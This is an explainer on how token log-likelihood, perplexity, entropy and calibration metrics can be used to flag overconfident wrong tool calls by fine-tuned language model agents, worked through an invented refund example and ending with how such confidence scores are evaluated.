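# Using Likelihood to Diagnose Overconfident Errors in Fine-Tuned Language Model Agents

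## Agents, fine-tuning and token probabilities

A language model agent is a computer program in which a large language model chooses what to do next and other software carries it out. Some of the text the model writes consists of commands, such as looking up an order or sending a refund. The model writes in tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a word, part of a word or a few digits, and it computes a probability for each one. These probabilities give every command a negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower when the model assigns the command a higher probability. Researchers use the NLL, and scores calculated from it, to guess which of an agent's actions are wrong.

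The method flags actions to which the model assigned a low probability, so it misses errors to which the model assigned a very high probability, including some of the most serious. Fine-tuning, further training that adapts a general model to a particular job, complicates the method because its purpose is to change those probabilities.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and chooses an action, the surrounding software executes it, and the result joins the text that the model reads before its next choice. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, write the history at step *t* as

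$$h_t = (x, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where *x* is the task, each *a* is an earlier action and each *o* is an observation, meaning whatever came back from a tool or a user. The next action is a draw from a probability distribution that depends on this history, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$. The symbol π stands for the policy, the rule that picks actions, which here is the language model. The full run of actions and observations in one attempt is a trajectory.

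The example flight-booking agent in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) can ask the customer about dates, call a function that searches a database, or think for a turn. The paper also divides the agent's surroundings into the log of past exchanges and the state of the database behind the tools. The model can read the log in full but sees the database only through the results of its own calls, so an agent that never looks up a price has no sound basis for writing one.

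The most important action here is the tool call. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) describes a tool call as a tool's name plus its arguments, which the model generates in the same sequence of tokens as the rest of its output. The software detects the call, runs the tool with those arguments and appends the result to the context. Under the usual interface, each action is a single call. *HyperTool* (2026) points out that a job with several dependent operations therefore needs a separate step for each one, and that the model has to carry values between steps by writing them out again. The model can make an error each time it copies a value.

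Suppose, then, that a shop fine-tunes an agent to handle refunds. (The case is invented.) A customer writes that one item from order A17 arrived broken. The agent looks up the order and gets back a list of ten items at 25 dollars each, 250 dollars in all. It then writes:

`issue_refund(order_id="A17", amount=250)`

The payment software sends 250 dollars instead of the correct 25 and returns a success message. The agent then tells the customer that the money is on its way.

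### From scores to probabilities

To see how confident the agent was in that call, start with a single token. At each position in the text the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs*, a page of documentation for its model-running software, defines logits as the raw outputs before softmax, and softmax is the function that turns them into probabilities:

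$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token *i*, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature setting. The exponential turns a modest lead in logits into a large lead in probability.

Say that after `amount=` only three tokens are in the running: `250` with a logit of 7, `25` with a logit of 4, and one other with a logit of 2. The formula gives:

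| Temperature | `250` | `25` | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 94.6% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

The software still has to pick a token. Greedy choice always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. Lowering the temperature concentrates the draw on the most probable token, and raising it spreads the draw more evenly. In vLLM, an engine that many developers use to run models on their own hardware, the default temperature is 1 and a temperature of zero means greedy choice. The top-p setting restricts the draw to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, `250` would be the only amount left in the example.

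None of these settings changes the logits. With greedy decoding, the shop's agent writes 250 every time. The alternative, 25, appears only in the token probabilities, which the conversation doesn't show.

(Where exactly the error sits depends on how the model cuts up numbers. If it writes numbers one digit at a time, the two amounts share their first two tokens, and everything turns on whether a `0` or a closing bracket comes third.)

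The probability of a whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the history and the earlier tokens in the call. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of that product.

The probabilities discussed so far were for text the model wrote itself, but teacher forcing gives them for any text. The engineer runs the model over an existing text and records the probability of each successive token, whether or not the model would have generated it. This takes only one forward pass, a single run of the network's computation, because the whole text is available from the start. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) uses teacher forcing to get an exact log-probability for every candidate answer to a question, including those the model would never produce on its own. vLLM can either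 return log-probabilities for the tokens of a prompt or force the engine to output a fixed sequence while still computing the real log-probabilities.

The shop can therefore score both the refund agent's actual call, with 250, and the correct call, with 25, from the same history. At temperature 1, the deciding token has a log-probability of about −0.06 in the first call and −3.06 in the second. This comparison is very informative, but it requires somebody to know already that 25 was correct.

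### Three kinds of fine-tuning

Training produced the probabilities in the table, and the shop did the last stage of that training itself. OpenAI's *Model optimization* distinguishes the three kinds of fine-tuning that matter here by what the developer supplies: inputs with desired outputs, examples of what works and what doesn't, or a feedback signal.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the first of these. The shop might collect a few thousand refund conversations that its human staff handled well. Training runs the model over each conversation by teacher forcing, computes the NLL of the outputs the model should learn, and adjusts the model's weights to lower that NLL. The diagnostic is the same quantity as this training loss, but computed on what the agent did, or should have done, in a new case.

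This somewhat limits the use of NLL as an independent check. Fine-tuning lowers the NLL of the training examples, so a call that resembles them also tends to get a low NLL, even though the amount may be wrong for this customer. If most of the shop's example conversations ended in a refund of the entire order, the order total would become a likely value after `amount=`.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model attempts the task, a grader scores the attempt, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes. Agents are often scored only at the end of the trajectory. In the simplest version, training uses that one score to reward or penalise every action, so it also rewards bad actions in attempts that succeeded overall.

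Zhu and colleagues measured one possible effect of this. As they trained a small model on a multi-turn coding task, its reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, but the average quality of its individual steps, measured by the share of unit tests each step's code passed, fell by 0.097. The model had mostly become better at recovering from errors and at keeping going over long tasks. Better recovery can make up for worse steps in a coding agent, which sees a failed test and gets another try, but it is little help to the refund agent, whose wrong call returns a success message and so gives it no sign of an error. Zhu and colleagues raise the same concern about financial and database operations, where a step may be impossible to undo.

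Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the main form of preference training. It trains on what OpenAI describes as "prompts and pairs of responses", with the better response in each pair marked. Training raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began. The shop could pair the 25-dollar call with the 250-dollar call, under the same history, and mark the first as preferred. Developers more often use DPO for matters of taste, such as tone, where no single answer is correct.

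### Why the refund error is hard to catch

Ordinary software checks won't find the shop agent's mistake. The function `issue_refund` exists, both arguments have the right type, the order is real, and 250 dollars is no more than the customer paid, so the call runs. Its success message then becomes part of the history, and the agent treats the refund as settled in later steps. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) opens with the same kind of case, in which a customer-service agent makes a refund call that is wrong but raises no error, and notes that the harm comes downstream, after execution.

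If the agent gives the same answer when run again, that doesn't show whether the call is sound or confidently wrong, because agents tend to repeat both. The agent here will probably repeat its answer. With the temperature-1 probabilities in the table, five new draws would all be 250 about three times in four, and 250 would nearly always have the majority. Deployed agents can be even more repetitive. When Zhao and colleagues drew five samples per call from two models in a widely deployed closed family, 94–96% of the resampled calls were identical. Agents from another family, though, varied enough for disagreement between samples to be a useful warning.

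The call also doesn't show how the mistake came about. The agent may habitually refund the order total, or the model may have given most of its probability to 25 and sampled 250 by chance. Both produce the same text, but token probabilities can help distinguish them. A score that flags unlikely actions would catch the chance error, which would have a high NLL, but miss the habitual one, which would have a low NLL. The shop's agent gave the wrong amount a probability of 94.6%, so its error looks habitual.

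### Who can read the probabilities

All of this supposes that the shop can see the numbers, and many commercial interfaces hide them. Oh and colleagues found this to be a serious obstacle for agents in particular, because most of the frontier models that people test on hard agent benchmarks don't consistently return probabilities. The situation in late 2026 differs from vendor to vendor:

- **Anthropic.** Claude has never returned log-probabilities, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers its interface for code written for OpenAI's models, lists the request for them as ignored and the corresponding field in the response as always empty. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any temperature below 1, which rules out asking for greedy choice.
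- **Google.** The company introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, in a post by Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, that promised developers a view of the model's choices. It later withdrew them. A developer posting as J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum whether their absence was a bug, and the reply was that this was working as intended for the 3.X models.
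- **OpenAI.** Developers must drop both temperature and log-probabilities from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support that setting. Some cheaper models in the family do.

Access can also be partial. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports that some closed interfaces return log-probabilities for the tokens a model generates but cannot score text supplied by the customer. Through such an interface, the shop could learn the probability its agent assigned to the 250-dollar call, but it could not use teacher forcing to score the 25-dollar one.

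An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, removes the restriction because whoever runs it can read every logit. Fine-tuned agents may increasingly be built on open-weight models. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing ones on January 6, 2027, so a shop that starts building its refund agent today has one more reason to train a model it can run itself.

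## What negative log-likelihood measures in an agent's action

A team that can read every logit still has to turn the logits into a score. A tool call of thirteen tokens has thirteen probabilities, and which ones the team uses and how it combines them can change which of two calls looks more doubtful.

For an action $a = (w_1, \ldots, w_m)$ and a history $h$, the NLL is a sum over the action's tokens:

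$$\mathrm{NLL}(a \mid h) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(w_j \mid h, w_{<j})$$

where $w_{<j}$ stands for the tokens of the action that precede token *j*. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, a token at 0.5 adds 0.69, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. Raising *e* to the power of minus the NLL gives back the probability of the whole call, its sequence probability.

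Dividing the NLL by *m* gives the mean per token, and perplexity is the exponential of that mean:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(a \mid h) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\,\mathrm{NLL}(a \mid h)\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 2 corresponds, on average, to a coin toss at each token. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) uses perplexity as a baseline for finding wrong tool calls, averaging over only the tokens of the call, not the prompt. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) uses its reciprocal, the length-normalised sequence probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Mean negative log-likelihood, perplexity and this normalised probability always put calls in the same order of confidence, so any of the three can be used for ranking, but the summed negative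 log-likelihood can give a different order.

### The refund call in numbers

This example uses rounder figures than the earlier table to simplify the arithmetic. Suppose the call `issue_refund(order_id="A17", amount=250)` has thirteen tokens. Twelve are template: the function name, the argument names, the punctuation and the order number, which the agent copies from the conversation. The model gives each of these a probability of 0.99. It gives the remaining token, `250`, a probability of 0.90, and the correct amount, `25`, a probability of 0.08 at the same position.

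The twelve template tokens add about 0.01 nats each, or 0.12 in total, and the amount adds 0.11. Suppose the template tokens in the correct call also have a probability of 0.99 each.

| | Call with `250` (written) | Call with `25` (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| NLL of the amount alone | 0.11 | 2.53 |
| NLL of the whole call | 0.23 | 2.65 |
| Mean NLL per token | 0.017 | 0.204 |
| Perplexity | 1.02 | 1.23 |
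| Length-normalised probability | 0.98 | 0.82 |

More than half of the wrong call's NLL comes from brackets, names and a copied order number. The normalised probabilities in the right-hand column are more misleading. The model gave the correct amount a probability of 0.08, yet the correct call gets a normalised probability of 0.82, because normalising averages the amount token with twelve tokens that are easy to predict.

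*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger et al., 2026) tested eight open-weight models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public set of requests with known correct calls. The average token probability was 0.97 for these calls, compared with 0.71 for answers to ordinary factual questions. The uncertainty in a call was typically concentrated in fewer than five tokens. Fewer than 90% of the calls were correct, so the average token probability overestimated the chance that a call was correct.

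### The written call and the correct call

The left column of the table gives the taken-action NLL, which measures how likely the model was to write what it wrote. It needs no label, so the shop can compute it before the refund goes out. The right column gives the reference-action NLL, which measures how much probability the model gave to the action it should have taken. Computing it requires the correct call, so the shop would use it for testing and for investigating errors afterward.

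When the agent is right, the taken action and the correct action have the same NLL because they are the same string. When it is wrong, the gap between the two NLLs distinguishes a confident error from near-indifference. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.90 to the wrong amount, `250`, and 0.08 to the correct amount, `25`, the NLLs are 0.11 and 2.53, and the agent is confidently wrong. If the probabilities were 0.50 and 0.48, the NLLs would be 0.69 and 0.73, and the agent would be close to indifferent. The taken-action NLL alone can't distinguish a confidently wrong agent from a confidently right one.

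Reference-action NLL can't fall below zero, but it has no upper limit. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) gives an example with four possible actions, where the score is the log-probability of the correct action minus that of a random guess. An agent that gives the correct action a probability of 0.999 scores about +1.4, while one that gives it 0.001 scores about −5.5. The paper treats this asymmetry as a nuisance for training because it makes rewards highly variable. But it is useful for finding overconfident errors, because a handful of them will stand out in a long list of test cases.

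A fixed reference can also reveal changes that don't show in behaviour. *NavBind* (2026), a study of models that steer a moving agent by written instructions, notes that the probabilities behind a generated action can shift while the action stays the same. It therefore holds a correct action sequence constant, changes the instruction, and uses teacher forcing to measure how much the sequence's likelihood changes. The shop could likewise edit the customer's message and measure how the probability of `25` changes.

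The scored text has to include whatever ends the answer, such as the closing bracket. Otherwise, in a model that writes numbers digit by digit, the probability computed for `25` also includes the probability of `250`. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* avoids this by adding an end marker to every candidate answer before summing its log-probabilities.

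Changing one token also changes the probabilities of the tokens after it. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, compared pairs of sentences that differ only in the word or two that should decide between them. Those words mattered more than the others, but they never accounted for all of the difference in perplexity, and on two grammar tasks they explained at most half of it. The table therefore simplifies by assuming that the rest of the refund call stays at 0.99. For an engineer who wants to know about the amount, the likelihood of the amount's own tokens is a better measure than the difference between two totals.

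### Which tokens to count

An agent's turn usually contains more than a tool call. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method, sorts the tokens into context, thinking and action. Context is everything the model reads, and thinking is the reasoning it writes before it acts. Action covers the points where the model commits to a decision: the end of the reasoning, the complete tool call and the token that ends the turn.

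If the NLL includes the agent's reasoning, the reasoning tokens can far outweigh the action. Two hundred reasoning tokens at a probability of 0.8 each have a combined NLL of about 45, compared with 0.23 for the refund call, and most of that 45 reflects ordinary freedom in phrasing. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore score only the committed action, whether a tool call or a message to the user. Zhu and colleagues compute action NLL from action tokens alone but include the reasoning when they compare whole trajectories under two models, so those two results aren't directly comparable.

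Zhao and colleagues narrow the score further by computing likelihoods only over the tokens of argument values within the call. In the refund case, this removes the template and leaves 0.11 for the written amount and 2.53 for the correct one, which is the contrast an engineer would want. Yeats and colleagues classify this kind of mistake, where the argument is plausible but wrong, as an "incorrect value".

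A score over argument values doesn't detect a call to the wrong function or a missing argument. It also favours generic values. A number that is common in all kinds of refund calls will have a low NLL whatever the customer wrote, so Zhao and colleagues also compare each value's likelihood with and without the request.

Ye and colleagues take an intermediate approach, keeping only the tokens where the model has to choose between something likely to be right and something likely to be wrong: whether to call at all, which function, which arguments, which values, and when to stop. They select these tokens with rules based on the call's syntax, which need no labels. For one model, Ministral, the rules kept 54% of the tokens. Dropping the rest had a modest effect. It brought the scores closer to the real rate of correct calls but hardly changed how well they ranked correct calls above wrong ones.

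### Sum, mean or worst token

Total NLL grows with the number of tokens. A correct call of forty tokens, each with probability 0.99, has an NLL of 0.40, so a shop that ranked its calls by total NLL would send it to a human reviewer before the wrong refund, which has an NLL of 0.23. To check for this effect, Ye and colleagues included the number of tokens among their scores. It was almost useless for predicting errors within a single type of task, and slightly better on some mixtures of single-call and multi-call tasks. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) warns that in written reasoning, too, an effect of length on the score can be mistaken for information about correctness.

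Taking the mean corrects for length, but a long run of likely tokens can make an unlikely one harder to detect. Suppose the correct refund call also included a 48-token note to the customer, with each token at a probability of 0.99. The refund amount would still have a probability of 0.08, but the normalised probability of the call would rise from 0.82 to 0.95. An agent could therefore look more confident in its calls merely because it had started adding notes.

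Taking the worst token avoids both problems. The score is then

$$\max_j\,\bigl[-\log p(w_j \mid h, w_{<j})\bigr]$$

and no amount of template can dilute it. It is, however, at the mercy of whichever token happens to be least likely, and that token may be trivial. Ye and colleagues show a wrong call by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which added an argument, `year=1882`, that didn't belong there. The model had some doubt at `year`. It also had some doubt between two kinds of quotation mark, which make no difference to what the software does.

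Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) argue in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that coarse averages can mask a local failure. They therefore keep several statistics for each step, including the minimum, variance and skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) of the token log-probabilities. Learning how much weight to give each statistic requires labelled trajectories. Combining scores across the steps of a task is a further problem.

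Zhu and colleagues define action NLL as a sum but describe their results as per-token, with averages of 12.20 and 10.25 for the actions of two models on command-line tasks. These figures are almost certainly sums, because a per-token mean of 12.20 would be a perplexity of about 200,000, which is worse than picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 150,000.

Scoring the same string in two different contexts avoids the length problem. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measures how an agent's probability of writing a particular failed call changes once the failure appears in its context. Both probabilities are for the same tokens, so the call's length and tokenization don't affect the sign of the difference.

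### Several correct wordings

An agent can often write the same action in more than one way. Suppose that on another order the model gives a probability of 0.3 to each of `25`, `25.0` and `25.00`. The correct refund has a total probability of 0.9, but each form has an NLL of 1.20. Judged by NLL, the agent seems far less sure of this correct amount than of the wrong `250`, which has an NLL of 0.11. Reference-action NLL has the same problem if the tester supplies only one of the three forms.

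The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all equivalent wordings before taking the logarithm:

$$-\log \sum_{a' \in E(a)} p(a' \mid h)$$

where $E(a)$ is the set of calls that would do the same thing as $a$. Spacing and the order of arguments are easy cases that a program can recognise. A free-text message to a customer has so many acceptable versions that nobody can list them, and its NLL says very little about whether the message is right.

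### Scores that compare the alternatives

If the possible answers are few, the natural step is to compare them only with one another. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, define normalised confidence as the sequence probability of the chosen answer divided by the total for all permitted answers:

$$\hat{c}(a \mid h) = \frac{p(a \mid h)}{\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} p(a' \mid h)}$$

If `250` and `25` are the only candidates, the wrong amount has a normalized probability of 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. They use this normalization for classification, where the labels are known in advance, and report that it separates right answers from wrong ones better than the raw product does.

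Normalised confidence depends heavily on which candidates are listed. If the list omits `250` and contains only `25` (at 0.08) and `10` (at 0.01), the correct amount, `25`, gets a normalised confidence of 0.89, although the agent would almost never write it. Gumaan's figures show how far normalised confidence can differ from behaviour. Over a fixed set of four candidate actions, the normalised probability of repeating a failed call was 0.54 after the failure, but under greedy choice the models reproduced that call exactly on 19% of items.

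Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the options:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of options, when all are equally likely. Because vocabularies are large and many interfaces return only the top few tokens, Bouchard and Chauhan rescale the top five probabilities to sum to 1 and compute the entropy at each position. They then convert each entropy into a confidence between 0 and 1 and average these over the action, which again dilutes the effect of any single position.

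*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (Xu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) computes entropy over the agent's possible actions instead of over tokens. Token entropy is high in free-form reasoning and very low in fixed formatting and copied arguments, for reasons that have little to do with the decision. The customer-service agent in the study can call one of sixteen tools or reply to the user, so it has seventeen options and a maximum entropy of 2.83 nats. Before the researchers tampered with any tool's output, the median entropy was about 0.005 nats, which means the agent was typically almost certain of its next action.

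That is a cleaner measure of the choice of tool, but it would miss the refund error because the agent was right to call `issue_refund` and the calculation doesn't include the amount. Xu and colleagues also caution that a concentrated distribution doesn't show that the agent is behaving correctly, so they separately record whether the most probable action is the reference action.

The margin is a simpler measure. It is the probability of the top option minus that of the runner-up, which is 0.82 for the refund amount. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) considers the margin at the first token of the model's output as a warning of a wrong tool choice. On the Berkeley requests, that token is rarely the tool's name, so the margin there usually doesn't measure the choice of tool. The paper's alternative is to sum the log-probabilities of the tokens in each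 tool's full name and take the margin between those sums.

Neither entropy nor margin depends on which option is correct. Swap the probabilities of `250` and `25` and both stay exactly as they were.

### When the reasoning has already settled the answer

Every formula so far conditions on the history, and for a model that reasons before it acts, the history includes the reasoning. Suppose the refund agent's reasoning concludes "refund the whole order" in 60% of runs and "refund the broken item" in 40%, and that the agent then writes the corresponding amount with probability 0.99. The amount's NLL will be 0.01 in nearly every run, right or wrong. Yet before the reasoning starts, the chance of a 250-dollar refund is only about 60%, which would be an NLL of about 0.5. With $z$ for the reasoning, the quantity that reflects this doubt is

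$$p(a \mid h) = \sum_z p(z \mid h)\, p(a \mid h, z)$$

and estimating it means drawing the reasoning afresh several times. A single pass over the finished text gives only $p(a \mid h, z)$ for the reasoning that the model happened to write.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) demonstrates the effect in models that answer questions about images. On one set of questions, reasoning that mentioned the predicted answer more often tended to come with a higher probability for that answer, even when it was wrong. In a small experiment, the researchers had a model reason and answer repeatedly with all its earlier text in context. The NLL was clearly above zero for the first answer but fell sharply towards zero after one round, though the model had received no new evidence. The effect can occur even when the answer doesn't appear word for word in the reasoning.

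Reference-action NLL has the same problem in reverse. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the log-probability of a known correct answer, given the reasoning already written, as a training reward. That makes sense for training, because the aim is to reward reasoning that leads to the answer. Using it to diagnose the refund agent needs more care, because after one unlucky chain of reasoning that ends in "refund the whole order", `25` will look nearly impossible, even if the agent would have reached it in four runs out of ten.

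Earlier actions in the history can have a similar influence. Gumaan tested six small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that recording a failed call and its error message in the history raised the log-likelihood of the same call by about 1 nat per token. The presence of the call's text alone accounted for 83% of the increase. A repeated call can therefore have a low NLL because the model is copying it.

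### The probability of writing and the probability of being right

The 0.90 on `250` is the probability that the agent writes `250` at that point, given this history. At a temperature of 1, it would do so in about nine runs out of ten, and the amount would be wrong every time.

An agent's probabilities can match its accuracy only over many cases. Of a thousand amounts that the agent wrote with a probability near 0.90, nine hundred might be correct, or six hundred, and the definition of NLL allows either. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) scores a tool by how much the log-likelihood of the model's answer drops when the tool is removed from the prompt. In one example, removing a document-retrieval tool lowered the mean log-likelihood per token from −0.13 to −2.69. The paper describes this drop as support for the answer the model gave, "whether or not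 that answer is correct."

Asking the model directly doesn't remove the gap between probability and correctness. For open-ended tasks, which have no list of permitted answers, Xie and colleagues ask the model whether its answer is correct, and normalise the probability of "Yes" against that of "No". This measure concerns correctness rather than wording, but it is still the probability that a model writes a certain word, and a model that is wrong about the refund can also be wrong about the "Yes". The shop can find out whether any of these numbers tracks correctness only by testing them on calls whose correctness it already knows.

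## How a confidence score is tested

To test a confidence score, a researcher needs a set of actions, each with a score and a label that marks it right or wrong. The score is well calibrated if, for example, actions scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten, and it discriminates well if right actions score higher than wrong ones. A score can do well on one of these tests and fail the other completely.

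### Calibration and discrimination

Write $c_i$ for the confidence in action *i*, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if the action is right and 0 if it is wrong. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the actions into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right actions in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

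$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

The Brier score and log loss need no bins. Both compare each confidence with its own label, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - Y_i)^2$$

$$\mathrm{Log\ loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[Y_i \log c_i + (1-Y_i)\log(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

Log loss is also a negative log-likelihood, but of the right-or-wrong labels instead of the action's text. It is lower when the confidence scores gave the observed labels a higher probability.

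All three measures require a confidence between 0 and 1, but discrimination depends only on how the scores rank the actions. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right action has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Rescaling the scores doesn't change AUROC as long as their order stays the same, so a tester can compute it directly from NLL by treating low NLL as high confidence.

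Suppose an agent takes ten actions with confidences 0.90, 0.91 and so on up to 0.99, and two of them are wrong. The average confidence is 0.945 and the share of right actions is 0.80. With a single bin, the gap is therefore 0.145 whichever two actions are wrong, but the other measures depend on which two they are. In the last column, every action has a confidence of 0.80 instead.

| | Errors at 0.90 and 0.91 | Errors at 0.98 and 0.99 | Constant 0.80 |
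|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration gap, one bin | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.166 | 0.198 | 0.160 |
| Log loss | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The constant score has the best calibration, Brier score and log loss of the three, but it is useless for choosing which action to check. The score in the first column is overconfident by 14.5 points, yet a reviewer who checked the two actions it scored lowest would find both errors.

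A single bin is realistic because tool calls get very high probabilities. The common choice of ten equal bins between 0 and 1 would put all ten of these actions in the last one. With two bins of five actions each, the ECE is instead 0.175 when the errors are the least confident actions and 0.225 when they are the most confident. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the choice of bins can change which method looks best, and that small samples push ECE upward.

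Their own experiment shows how separate the two properties are in practice. An agent answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require it to combine facts from several articles, and at each step stated the probability that its final answer would be right. Fitting a non-decreasing curve from stated to observed success cut the ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, but AUROC stayed at 0.59. Recalibration changed what the numbers meant without making them better at separating successes from failures. (Nor, as Lin and colleagues prove, do calibrated confidences in single steps guarantee a calibrated confidence in the whole task.)

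### When errors are rare

AUROC can be high even when most of a monitor's flags are false alarms. Suppose 10 calls in 1,000 are wrong, and a threshold flags 8 of them along with 99 of the 990 right ones. The monitor catches 80% of errors and raises a false alarm on only 10% of right calls. But a reviewer has to read 107 calls to find 8 errors, so only 7.5% of the flags catch an error.

That last figure is precision, the share of flagged calls that are wrong, and the 80% is recall, the share of wrong calls that the monitor flags. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision across all levels of recall. It depends heavily on which class is the target. The ten-action example with the errors at the top has the worst possible ranking, yet its AUPRC (computed as average precision) is 0.16 for finding errors and 0.64 for finding right actions. A random order would score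 roughly the target class's share of the actions, which is 0.2 for errors and 0.8 for right actions, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

A risk-coverage curve is closer to the decision the shop has to make. The agent executes its most confident actions and passes the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of actions it executes, and risk is the error rate within that share. If the two errors have the lowest confidence scores, reducing coverage to 80% lowers the risk from 20% to zero. If they have the highest scores, the eight executed actions include both errors, and the risk rises to 25%, which is worse than with no review at all.

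The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) reduces such a curve to one number. It divides the score's improvement over random rejection by the improvement that a perfect ranking would give. A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than random rejection, and a negative value is worse than random rejection.

The choice among these ranking measures may not matter much for picking a score. When Bouchard and Chauhan ranked their scores for five models on four sets of tasks, the AUROC ranking had a median rank correlation of 0.94 with the AUPRC ranking and 0.95 with the PRR ranking. The choice between measuring calibration and measuring ranking matters far more. On the HotpotQA runs, ECE, Brier score and AUROC each gave a different order for the same five confidence estimates.

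### Where the labels come from

**Execution.** A program runs the action and checks what happens. This method works well for code with good tests, but it would mark the refund agent's wrong call as correct.

**Matching a recorded action.** The tester compares the agent's action with one recorded in advance. On Mind2Web, a collection of human web sessions, *AdaptAgent* (2024) counts a step as correct only if the agent chose the right page element, the right operation and, where needed, the right text. It counts a task as correct only if the whole sequence matches the human's. These labels are precise and easy to produce, but they mark valid alternatives as errors. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) notes that web applications often allow several valid routes to the same goal.

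The tester can check the final state by letting the agent finish and then inspecting the database. This catches a $250 refund where $25 was due, whatever steps the agent took to issue it. Bouchard and Chauhan took their labels from checks like this, along with checks on responses and required actions. The drawback is that the label applies to the whole trajectory, so if the agent takes twelve good actions and one bad one, all thirteen are labeled "failed".

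**A judge model** is a second language model that reads the attempt and decides whether it succeeded. Judges can assess free text and unfamiliar approaches, but they miss more errors than their overall accuracy suggests. After reinforcement learning for this task, the judge in *SWE-Critix* (2026) classified 78% of coding-agent trajectories correctly but recognised only 64% of the failed ones. Before that training, the same model classified nearly every failed trajectory as a success.

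*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. It found that 61 relied on automated labels, and that only 14 of those compared the labels with human judgements.

### What wrong labels do to the result

If labels are wrong at random with probability *p*, AUROC shrinks towards 0.5. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give the relation

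$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2p)\,\mathrm{AUROC} + p$$

so with one label in ten wrong, a perfect score measures 0.90. That holds when half the actions are wrong, which is seldom true of a deployed agent. The general relation, in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019), is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (\theta-\theta')\,\mathrm{AUROC} + \frac{1-\theta+\theta'}{2}$$

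where θ is the share of truly right actions among those labelled right, and θ′ is their share among those labelled wrong.

Mislabelling lowers the measured AUROC much more when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 actions are wrong and the labeller mislabels 10% of each group. The actions labelled "wrong" then include 90 real errors and 90 correct actions, so θ′ is 0.5, while θ is 0.99. A perfect score would have a measured AUROC of 0.74, and a score with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.65. A modest published AUROC may therefore be due as much to labelling errors as to a weak score.

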